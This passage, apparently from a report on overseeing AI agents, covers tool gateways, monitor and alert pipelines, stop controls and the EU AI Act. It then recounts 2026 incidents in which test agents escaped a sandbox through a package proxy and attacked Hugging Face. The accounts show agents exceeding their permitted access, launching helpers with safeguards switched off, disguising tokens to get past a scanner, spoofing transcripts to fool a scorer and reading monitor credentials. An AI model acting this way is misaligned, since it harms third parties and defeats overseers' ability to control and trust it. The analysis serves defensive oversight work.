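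These figures describe code, not how people use it. A server that runs on one programmer's machine and serves one agent may have no second caller to confuse with the first. The flaw matters more when several agents share a server or other machines can reach it, as happens when companies centralise their tools.

A gateway can help by identifying each agent before forwarding its call, as long as the server accepts calls only from the gateway. But if the gateway uses one account for all agents, the database's log lists the gateway as the caller every time. The gateway's log is then the only record of which agent made each call, so investigators have nothing to check it against. Giving each agent its own database account would keep the caller's identity in the database's log, but there would be more accounts to manage. The July revision calls for clients to name themselves in every request, which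 makes logs easier to read, but a program can give a false name.

### A production gateway and its replicas

Li and colleagues describe a tool gateway that Alibaba Cloud had run for eight months in five regions. It gives agents access to roughly 10,000 operations across 315 of the company's products. The gateway authenticates each caller and replaces the caller's credentials with those the tool's system expects. Its rules determine which tools each caller can list, search for and call.

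Apart from any security benefit, much of the gateway's appeal is that it saves time and money. When an agent had to choose among 372 tools, the choice took 55.7 seconds on average and used about 506,000 tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge. When the gateway first narrowed the list to the 15 most relevant tools, the choice took 6.2 seconds and about 21,000 tokens. These savings also help oversight, because they give programmers less reason to bypass the gateway.

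Alibaba Cloud runs many replicas of the gateway, identical copies that share the traffic. This can cause problems when a tool server stores information from earlier calls in a session, because a later call may reach a replica that didn't handle the earlier ones. When a session begins, the gateway gives the client one session number and the tool server issues another. The gateway records the pair in a central store, so any replica can look up where to send the next call. Some older connections also require the reply to leave through the replica the client first connected to. For these connections, the replicas pass requests and replies to each other through a shared message channel.

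Li and colleagues found that the lookups soon accounted for most of the delay. With a single replica, requests took 4.6 milliseconds on average. With four replicas, the average rose to 16.3 milliseconds, and the slowest 1% of requests took more than 55 milliseconds. When the gateway kept no sessions, the average stayed at about 2.8 milliseconds however many replicas there were.

The replicas removed the dependence on any one gateway machine but added a dependence on the central store. In the worst case, three requests from a client caused six exchanges with the store and message channel, which the engineers call a performance bottleneck and a reliability risk. Alibaba Cloud is now moving towards session numbers that identify the replica that owns each session, so that other replicas can find that replica without the store.

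The July revision goes further and removes sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a reference, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument. Replicas that handle only the new version no longer need a shared table of sessions, but they still need the same rules, credentials and way of identifying callers.

### The argument for one checkpoint

Son argues for putting the gateway in the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what every other program can do. The argument starts with safety libraries, which programmers add to an agent's own software. A library has the same rights as the agent, so the agent's software can skip the library's check or change the result. Each team must also remember to install the library and connect it properly.

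A central gateway applies the same rules to everyone. It can also cover agents built with different frameworks, because they all call tools with the same kind of MCP message. A team that changes frameworks therefore remains under the same control. Overseers then have one mechanism to verify instead of a separate one in every application. Anderson reached a similar conclusion in 1972, when he advised the Air Force to centralise security functions in one or a few program modules.

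Son built such a gateway into an experimental operating system called Anima OS. Agents run in a sandbox and can affect the rest of the machine only through functions that the kernel provides. The gateway checks each tool call's format, the agent's trust level and rate of calls, and whether the call matches known attack patterns. A judge model then assesses the call, and a set of 12 rules determines the final decision. Each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so that later changes to an entry can be detected.

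A single checkpoint lets engineers count which routes it covers. Son listed 59 routes from agents to the system. The gateway checked 43 of them, and ten others were harmless because they only read descriptions or touched nothing that needed protection. The remaining six could store and fetch data or exchange messages without any check, so engineers can use the count to see what to fix. An earlier version of the paper had claimed complete coverage of 123 routes, but Son withdrew that claim after rebuilding the test. The withdrawal suggests that nobody should accept a claim of complete coverage without seeing the list of routes.

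Son's criticism of libraries is sound, but it supports any gateway that the agent cannot alter, including one on a separate machine. The kernel adds coverage of actions that never become MCP messages, such as writing directly to a file, but the gateway then depends on the whole kernel, about 194,000 lines of code. Anderson considered GCOS III too large to verify at roughly that size, and a line of code usually becomes several instructions. Son does not account for attacks on the kernel itself.

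The gateway also misclassified some calls. In a test with 101 tool calls that Son wrote and labelled, it let through 7 of the 37 dangerous calls and blocked 9 of the 64 harmless ones. Without the judge model, it let through 27 of the dangerous calls.

The gateway is also limited by speed, because all agents on the machine share one judge model that handles one call at a time. Under an ordinary operating system, Son measured 358 milliseconds per check, which allows about 2.8 calls per second. On Anima OS itself, with a different set of prompts, a check took 2.6 seconds on average, which allows fewer than 25 calls a minute for the whole machine. A single busy agent could delay every other agent's work, and if the judge model is unavailable, the gateway fails closed for all of them.

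### What a single checkpoint concentrates

A mistake in a shared policy reaches every agent. Suppose ten teams each maintain their own rules, and each set has an independent 2% chance of an error that exposes the orders table. The chance that at least one team has the error is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

With one shared policy, the chance is 2%, but an error exposes the table to all ten teams' agents. The expected number of exposed teams is 0.2 in both cases. The shared policy is better if the company uses the effort it saves to test the rules more thoroughly, because this lowers the chance of an error. It is worse if ten simultaneous incidents do more than ten times the harm of one, for example because the people on duty can investigate only one at a time. A company can reduce the risk of simultaneous incidents by applying each new rule to a single team first.

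The gateway also holds every agent's permissions, so an intruder who takes it over can do whatever any agent could do. *Protection of Information*, a set of notes on older security principles, lists both "complete mediation", a check on every access, and "least common mechanism", sharing as little machinery as possible. The first principle favors a single gateway and the second counts against it. One way to respect both is to have the gateway check every call while the systems behind it keep their own limits. If the coding agent's database account has no right to delete the orders table, the database will refuse a command to delete it even if the gateway wrongly approves the command or an intruder controls the gateway. This works only if the gateway doesn't hold an administrator's password.

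A gateway doesn't cover tools that agents reach by another route. A coding agent that can run shell commands may be able to start a database program directly, and a programmer can install a new MCP server on a laptop in minutes. A well-kept central log can make these bypasses harder to notice, because it looks complete to anyone who doesn't know about them. As with a model gateway, the company can check the log against records that the gateway doesn't write, such as the database's list of connections.

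Replicas keep the gateway running when one copy crashes or receives more calls than it can handle, but they do not resolve any of these three objections. Every replica loads the same rules, so an error in the rules affects all of them. Each one also needs access to the same credentials, which gives an intruder more machines to attack. If an action bypasses the gateway, no replica checks it.

Replicas can even weaken a rule while a company is changing it. Suppose the company withdraws the coding agent's permission to delete tables, but one of four replicas fails to load the new policy. If each call goes to a replica at random, the agent has a 25% chance of getting the deletion through on its first attempt. If it tries up to five times, the chance is:

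1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

An agent that treats a refusal as a temporary fault and retries will therefore probably succeed, without intending to evade the rule. Engineers can catch this by having each replica record its policy version with every decision and raise an alert when the versions differ for more than a few minutes.

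## Monitors, alerts and the people who answer them

If the tool gateway lets the coding agent delete the orders table, the company depends on its monitor and alert path. Every part has to work, from the software that records the command to the control that stops the agent.

| Link | How it can fail | How someone could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | No software records the command | Compare the log with the database's own records |
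| Delivery | The record never reaches the monitor, or arrives hours late | Count the records sent and received |
| Score | The monitor rates the deletion as routine cleaning | Test the monitor with known bad actions |
| Threshold | The score falls just below the alert level | Read a sample of actions below that level |
| Alert | The message goes to an abandoned channel | Send test alerts that require an answer |
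| Queue | The alert waits behind hundreds of others | Track the age of the oldest unread alert |
| Person | Everyone assumes that a colleague is dealing with it | Require a named person to accept each alert |
| Decision | The reviewer dismisses a true alert | Have a second person reread some dismissed alerts |
| Stop command | The control reports success while the agent carries on | Check the agent's processes and the database directly |

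Without the checks in the last column, the company would probably learn of most of these failures when a customer asked about a missing order.

### Runs that the monitor never receives

A monitor's accuracy figures cover only the actions it receives. In its April 2026 risk update on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes how it monitors agents that its own staff use. One monitor reads all of the model's output, including its written reasoning, from the most common agent programs for most employees. A second reads both input and output, but samples only 25% of the exchanges in which those programs act and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use.

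The 25% sample covers more than it seems to, because each input repeats the conversation so far. One late sample can therefore show the monitor everything that came before. The 0.2% sample is much weaker. If the monitor samples each exchange independently, the chance that it reads any part of a run with 100 exchanges is:

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

A sample like this can show how often a common fault occurs, but it will usually miss a single disaster.

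In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests in an outside company's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. According to a letter from the Office of US Rep. Casar, which draws on Anthropic's own answers, the earliest incident went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, so it found the incidents because of a competitor's announcement rather than an alert.

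Both companies have since widened their coverage. Anthropic extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents that run on its frontier models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring did not cover all work in which models used tools. For every model at least as capable as its Sol model, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools. For the more capable Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model has tools.

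Individual users can still fall outside such rules. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of a later Anthropic report on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic neither logged nor monitored this employee's use of AI. Because of old instructions, the agent launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record.

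A single setting can also disable both a check and its log. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that this happened on the platforms where outside contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use switched off the platforms' bioweapon filters and the record of what those filters would have flagged, while roughly 50,000 people had access.

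Anthropic could investigate afterwards because it still had the raw transcripts. It had a newer model read every message people had sent, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Employees read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company now considers undiscovered gaps of this kind more likely. To be able to recover from such a gap, an overseer should store the raw records separately, so that the setting that disables the monitor doesn't also stop the recording.

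### Records that the agent can change

A log can be inaccurate even if all of it reaches the monitor. If the coding agent can write to the log on its own machine, it can delete or overwrite entries, by mistake or on purpose. Anthropic notes that its logs of training runs allow later investigation "absent tampering". Immediately copying each entry to storage that the agent cannot reach protects it from later changes, as with gateway logs, but does not prevent false statements in text that the agent writes itself, especially its reasoning.

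Developers monitor this reasoning because models often state in it what they are doing and why. In its July post on long-running models, OpenAI describes a model that tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the token and wrote, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A monitor reading either statement could easily detect the evasion.

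Training can make a model's reasoning less reliable as a record. If rewards depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, it may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while acting as before. Anthropic tries hard to avoid basing rewards on reasoning, but found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its training runs to do so by accident. It froze changes to its production training environments for about a month in April 2026 and rebuilt the system, partly to make such accidents less likely.

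In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model pursues a hidden second task, Anthropic's monitor flagged 97% of the attempts when the model wrote out its reasoning first and 94% when it did not. The actions alone were apparently enough to expose most attempts. But misleading reasoning could be worse than none, since it might lead the monitor to classify deleting an orders table as routine.

### Scores, thresholds and false alerts

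The share of bad actions that a monitor catches depends heavily on who chose the actions. Anthropic's monitor flagged every artificial transcript in a set that showed dangerous behaviour. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then spent three weeks trying to get past the company's monitoring. The monitor was largely effective against 7.5 of ten medium-effort strategies, by Anthropic's count, but caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy.

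Long records also make bad actions harder to find. On a set of 20 difficult cases, the monitor flagged 87%. The figure fell to 63% when researchers put a long stretch of harmless activity before each case, and to 32% when they added another stretch after it. Anthropic considers the last condition less realistic, because its monitor checks the record many times during a single run. The drop is a reason to have the coding agent's monitor read the record every few minutes instead of once at the end of the day.

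Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a large company's agents take one million actions a day, of which 0.01%, or 100, are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones:

100 × 0.90 = 90 true alerts

999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

90 / 1,090 ≈ 0.08

Only about 8% of the alerts are true. Reading all of them at five minutes each takes about 91 hours every day, which is full-time work for 18 people on a 35-hour week. A reviewer who dismissed every alert unread would be right about 92% of the time, so a manager who looked only at overall accuracy might think this reviewer was doing well.

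The company can reduce the work by raising the threshold, but then more harmful actions will trigger no alert. The middle row of the table below repeats the example, and the other two use different invented rates. The company pays for 40 hours of review a day, enough for 480 alerts. Reviewers take alerts in random order and judge each one correctly.

| Threshold | Harmful actions flagged, out of 100 | False alerts | Hours needed to read all alerts | Harmful actions that reviewers read |
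|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98 | 10,000 | 841 | 5 |
| Middle | 90 | 1,000 | 91 | 40 |
| High | 60 | 100 | 13 | 60 |

With the high threshold, the monitor misses 40 harmful actions and the reviewers read all the rest. With the low threshold, it misses only two, but the reviewers leave 93 others unread in the queue. A company could therefore advertise a 98% detection rate while having the worst oversight in the table.

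Reviewers can do better by reading the highest-scoring alerts first. At the middle threshold, they would start with the same 160 alerts that the high threshold produces, which include 60 harmful actions. They would then have time for 320 of the other 930 alerts, where they would find about 10 more harmful actions, for a total of about 70. Lowering the threshold further would not change what they see, because they would run out of review hours before reaching the extra alerts.

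Developers also use software to filter alerts. In April 2026, each of Anthropic's two monitors flagged about 1% of the traffic it read. The company reports that a second automated stage removed 95% of the flags from one of them. In all, researchers read about 50 runs a week. To test the second stage, staff mixed five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day's traffic, and it surfaced four.

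The same stage failed on two real incidents. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of cluster jobs by mistake, and the monitor flagged both deletions, but neither flag reached a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focused on more catastrophic kinds of harm. The company regularly changes these filters without measuring how many true flags each change removes. Since flags reach researchers only through this stage, a bad filter setting can hide incidents that even an excellent monitor catches.

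### Alerts that nobody owns

Some people who receive alerts leave them for someone else to handle, as seems to have happened with LiteLLM's exposed master key. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an organisation has to assign oversight to particular people, train them and give them a defined place in its structure, rather than expect oversight to arise incidentally.

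Those people also need to recognise when they should act and have the control to do so. Otherwise, as Gaube and colleagues warn, they have responsibility without the power to prevent harm, which creates an illusion of human control. In the running example, the engineer who knows how much the orders table matters may not be allowed to stop another team's agent, while the operator who is allowed to stop it may not know what the table contains.

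OpenAI's August rules address part of this problem. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. If a critical security boundary seems to be at stake, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In many organisations, the agent would keep working while people discussed the flag.

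Paging three teams makes it more likely that someone responds, but each team may assume that another has taken charge. The rule also depends on a person acting when the 30 minutes are over. An automatic pause would remove that dependency, though a faulty monitor could then halt a lot of legitimate work.

The monitor in OpenAI's July post pauses a session automatically and lets the user decide whether work resumes. The user knows the task and has a reason to answer quickly, since the work has stopped. But the user also wants the work finished and may be too ready to treat the alert as false. For a serious alert, it would be safer to also require approval from someone who gains nothing from the session.

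Anthropic's review of its training environments, the tasks on which models practise, shows what can happen when flags outnumber reviewers. The flags did not concern live actions, but each one, like an alert, needed a person's decision. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. During a month-long freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could obtain by cheating. It also found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

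### Reading afterwards or holding the action

A monitor that reads the record after the command has run delays nobody's work, so it can use a slow, expensive model. It can also take into account how the run ended and connect events that look harmless separately. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time. Reviewing the record afterwards can't save the orders table, but it may stop the agent before it deletes another one, and it shows engineers what to fix. Anthropic relies on this kind of review where people can reverse the consequences, or where the harm is small compared with the value of discovering the behaviour.

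A check that must clear an action before it runs can prevent the deletion. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

This protection delays every action. At the 358 milliseconds that Son measured for a judge model, checking one million actions a day would add about 99 hours of waiting, spread across all the agents. False alerts also do more harm, because each one stops legitimate work as well as taking up a reviewer's time. In the example, four reviewers on duty around the clock could clear 1,152 held actions a day. With 1,090 arriving, they would have almost no spare capacity, so agents would still be waiting long after a busy hour had ended.

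A company that wants people to approve actions therefore has to choose those actions carefully. Anthropic's testers became much worse at refusing dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, so frequent approvals also weaken the check. For the coding agent, the gateway might ask only about deletions in the production database. It should show the programmer how many rows the command would remove, and the approval should apply only to that exact command. Otherwise, the agent could change the command after the programmer approved it.

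A refusal also gives the agent information about the check. OpenAI's earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a barrier, but its long-running model often kept trying. Anthropic's classifier ends the task, which leaves the agent fewer chances to search for a way around the check. During training, a model could also earn rewards by learning to evade the classifier, so Anthropic modified the version it uses in training to avoid encouraging this.

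OpenAI's July monitor, which can pause a run partway through, takes a middle course. To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The company gives no percentages, and the model may not have misbehaved in the same way each time, so the result is encouraging but imprecise. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

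Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI estimates that its August system uses about 20% as much as the model activity it monitors. The system limits this by running simple detectors on the model's internal activity for every piece of text the model produces, and sending only suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. Anything the simple detectors miss never reaches the investigators, so better investigators would not catch it.

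### The stop command

To stop the coding agent, an engineer needs a network route, valid credentials and the right session number. The command also has to reach everything the agent has started. Deleting the agent's virtual key at the model gateway prevents new replies, but does not stop a database command that is already running. Ending the agent's process does not affect a job the agent has handed to a cloud provider. The engineer may need all of these controls, and the permissions to use them, within a few minutes.

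Helper agents make it easier to miss something. In one of OpenAI's replays, the model launched a second coding session with its usual safeguards switched off, although it didn't need to. A stop button that ended only the main session could have left the second one running.

In another replay, some processes had frozen, and the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on its machine. The attempt timed out. If it had succeeded, it would also have ended any monitor or stop control running there under the same account. OpenAI rated both incidents low severity, which seems fair given the harm done. But the second incident is still a good reason to run the stop control on a different machine, under an account the agent cannot use.

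Engineers can test the control by regularly stopping a harmless agent that has launched helpers and a long database job. They should then inspect the processes and the database, because the control's own message is not enough, as the Windows user with the erased projects found. Engineers also need to decide what should happen to unfinished work. If the agent is moving orders between two tables, an abrupt stop could leave some orders in both tables or in neither.

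When a company can't tell which sessions are dangerous, it may have to stop a whole class of work. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided workload by workload what could resume. To make a stop this broad, a company needs a complete list of the places where its models run.

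### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require some AI systems to have a stop control. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems for listed uses such as the administration of justice. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to:

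- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The Act qualifies these requirements with the words "as appropriate and proportionate". The coding agent would probably not count as high-risk just because it works on a company's database.

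Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority. Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and suspend it when risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise. Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between the two articles, because a provider may specify an elaborate oversight procedure that the deployer has no clear duty to implement. If they are right, a provider could supply a stop button while the deployer has nobody watching for the alerts that should prompt its use.

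None of these duties applies yet, because the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system. A major reason was delays in the technical standards meant to turn the Act's general wording into specific requirements.

### Fast and irreversible actions

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that a stop button can do what Article 14 assumes. An emergency switch that shuts a system down after certain events works only if someone has specified those events in advance, which is often impossible when an agent faces a new situation. Restoring an earlier state isn't always possible, because some actions leave no safe state to return to. People may also be unable to follow agents that work at superhuman speed or interact with many others. Closer supervision could help, but it would reduce the autonomy that makes agents useful.

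The point about specifying events applies mainly to automatic switches, because a person can press a stop button in response to something nobody foresaw. But the person has to hear about the event in time. OpenAI's two 30-minute limits add up to an hour, which is 400 times as long as the nine-second PocketOS deletion and too large a gap for faster reviewers to close.

Delaying the harm can give people time to respond to an alert. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions leaves ample time for an alert path that takes an hour. In the running example, the tool gateway could rename the orders table and delete it two days later, while the agent continues with other work. This protects the table even if nobody predicted why an agent might delete it. The company only has to recognise that deletion is hard to reverse, which is much easier than listing every way an agent could go wrong.

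The delay means that the company has to store data it wanted to remove, and software that expects the table to be gone may fail. Somebody also has to classify the actions correctly, and an agent with a general database tool can destroy data without a deletion command, for instance by overwriting every row. A cautious gateway would hold any action it did not recognise as reversible, which would return some of the work to the reviewers.

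Some actions also cannot be reversed. OpenAI's long-running model once had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it also published them on GitHub. It did so in a proposed change to a public project where participants compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the proposal, but other participants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it. Only a check that held the proposal before publication could have kept the results private.

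## Sandbox exits and the 2026 escapes from test environments

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, so it can protect other people's systems even when no gateway or monitor recognises an action as harmful. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a sandbox through the one route OpenAI had permitted and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### Why builders leave an exit

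An agent in a sandbox has a working computer, usually a container or virtual machine, with its own files and programs. The operators control the computer's network connections separately, typically by blocking all but a few destinations. If the coding agent's sandbox permits connections only to the database, the agent can't send customers' orders to an outside website, even if an attacker has persuaded it to try.

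Few operators can cut a sandbox off from the network entirely, because most programs rely on other people's packages, and an agent that can't install them will fail many ordinary tasks. Operators could copy packages into the sandbox beforehand, but they would have to guess which ones the agent will need. They can instead use a package proxy, a server that downloads packages from public libraries when an agent asks for them and keeps copies. The agent connects only to the proxy, so operators can log and restrict downloads in one place.

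According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the sandboxes in its research environment got packages from Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Some sandboxes could also read web pages through a second service, WebCache. When OpenAI disclosed the incident on July 21, it said that the agents in the evaluation that led to the attack could use the network only to install packages through Artifactory (OpenAI, 2026).

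A package proxy needs internet access to fetch packages, so it is all that separates the agent from the internet. It is a large program designed to manage packages rather than to contain an intruder. If an agent can make the proxy fetch something else, the agent can reach the internet even if the operators have blocked every other connection. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls correctly blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got there through Artifactory, the package proxy.

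A shared proxy also connects the sandboxes to each other. OpenAI wanted to keep its agents apart, but they all used the same Artifactory, where each could see what the others had downloaded and leave something for them to find. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) note in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that Artifactory does not seem designed to prevent this. Artifactory was therefore a single point of failure for isolating the agents both from the internet and from each other.

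### The warnings before the attack

On May 12, during training, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board. On May 26, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

An internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and going online at about that time, but the information did not reach the people who could have closed the exit. The leaders who handled the security incident in July were unaware of the board and of what the agents' communication meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

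On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. They were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can attack software through a particular flaw. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

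Every part of the alert path had worked up to that decision. OpenAI doesn't give the staff's reasons. The staff may have expected a hacking evaluation to produce activity that looked like hacking, in which case the purpose of the test made a true alert easier to dismiss.

The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory late on July 4. The crash set off another alert, and OpenAI responded more firmly to the outage than it had to discovering an intrusion. This time, responders found the unauthorised administrator account and took the server offline.

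Its engineers removed a credential that many agents had shared, blocked the known routes, and brought a rebuilt Artifactory online at 01:16 UTC on July 6. The rebuild happened to erase the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

At 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the new server started, agents reached the internet through it. The repairs covered the flaws that OpenAI knew about, but the agents found others. OpenAI had also trained the main model while the board and the internet route existed, so erasing the messages didn't remove what the model had learned. By the evening of July 8, the agents had a new board.

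### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Among those that later joined the attack, about 95% ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI gave some of them enough compute to work for days.

Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that could not solve its task or give up had plenty of time to look for a way around it.

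About 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13 and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. On July 10, one of them found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them. Early on July 11, agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers, and at 16:07 UTC they ran their first command there. Less than 13 hours later, they had gained administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Around 700 agents took part in the intrusion.

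OpenAI first described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer, which they believed would also read their transcripts to check how they had got the answers. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

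At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process ended them, but don't know which one. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so nobody there could have stopped the agents in response to it.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, locked the remaining agents out on July 13 and announced the breach on July 16. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected its own data.

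The agents had meanwhile turned to OpenAI's internal systems. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security alert reported unusual activity connected with Artifactory. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets and became administrators of a research cluster. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the secrets included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that any agent used them against the tool, but an intruder who can reach a monitor's credentials may be able to silence it.

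On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies connected their investigations. OpenAI thus learned of the attack a week after Hugging Face had ended it, a delay that Forlini (2026) emphasises in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI might have taken longer to find out if the agents had left its own systems alone. In that case, Hugging Face might have made the connection first, since its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory.

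Hugging Face, the victim, depended on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai to analyse the attack because it couldn't rely on an American one, according to Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*.

### Missing monitors and falsified records

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning (chain of thought). They covered many of its advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI also ran the evaluations without the classifiers that block dangerous requests in its products, to measure everything the models could do. Apart from general security tools, it was relying on the sandbox, which depended on Artifactory.

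A monitor would have had plenty of evidence in what the agents wrote. One agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token and that this was arguably unauthorised. A second agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, but carried on after another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. Others recognised the attack as unethical and refused to join.

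The records of the agents' actions were less dependable than their reasoning. Agents developed a way to make the transcript show one command while a different one ran, in order to fool a scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%. The cases they found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but returned "SPOOFTEST". More careful falsification would have been harder to find, so 7% is best read as a minimum.

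OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That appears to conflict with the altered transcripts, which OpenAI itself supplied. Both accounts could be true if the monitors read a different record, but neither explains the discrepancy, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. An investigator could compare OpenAI's transcripts with the agent actions that Hugging Face recovered, which SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* puts at roughly 17,600.

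The agents set up their falsifications with earlier commands that remained visible, and they made little effort to disguise their reasoning. A monitor reading whole transcripts would probably have detected something, but one that checked only the latest command and its result could have missed it.

### Whether production safeguards would have caught it

OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Part of its evidence is that its classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym. They almost certainly would have, because ExploitGym's tasks require attacks. But flagging that work doesn't show that a classifier could distinguish an attack on the assigned target from an attack on Hugging Face, and a classifier that blocked both would make the evaluation impossible.

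OpenAI also built a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with a public product's instructions and surrounding software. If that reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and a single agent found the credentials that the others used. The number of attackers might have fallen further, since many agents joined only because they found others already attacking. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives no counts.

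In another experiment, OpenAI tested its auto-review system, a judge model that examines certain tool calls before they run, on records of the incident. The judge would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI does not say how many records it tested or how many harmless actions the judge would have blocked.

The most specific claim is OpenAI's statement that its current chain-of-thought monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. But the company also says that it used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitor better at finding this kind of behaviour. If the current system includes those improvements, it was tested on an incident that had been used to improve it. A fairer test would use incidents that played no part in tuning the monitor.

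An earlier alert would also have needed a better response. OpenAI's staff saw the first escape about 46 days before the breach, and the June 27 alert came 14 days before it. Both gave staff much more warning than the day or so OpenAI claims its monitor would have given. The monitor's alert might have been clearer, and OpenAI now has stricter rules for responding, but replaying old transcripts can't show what the people on duty would have decided.

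### The limits of the outside investigation

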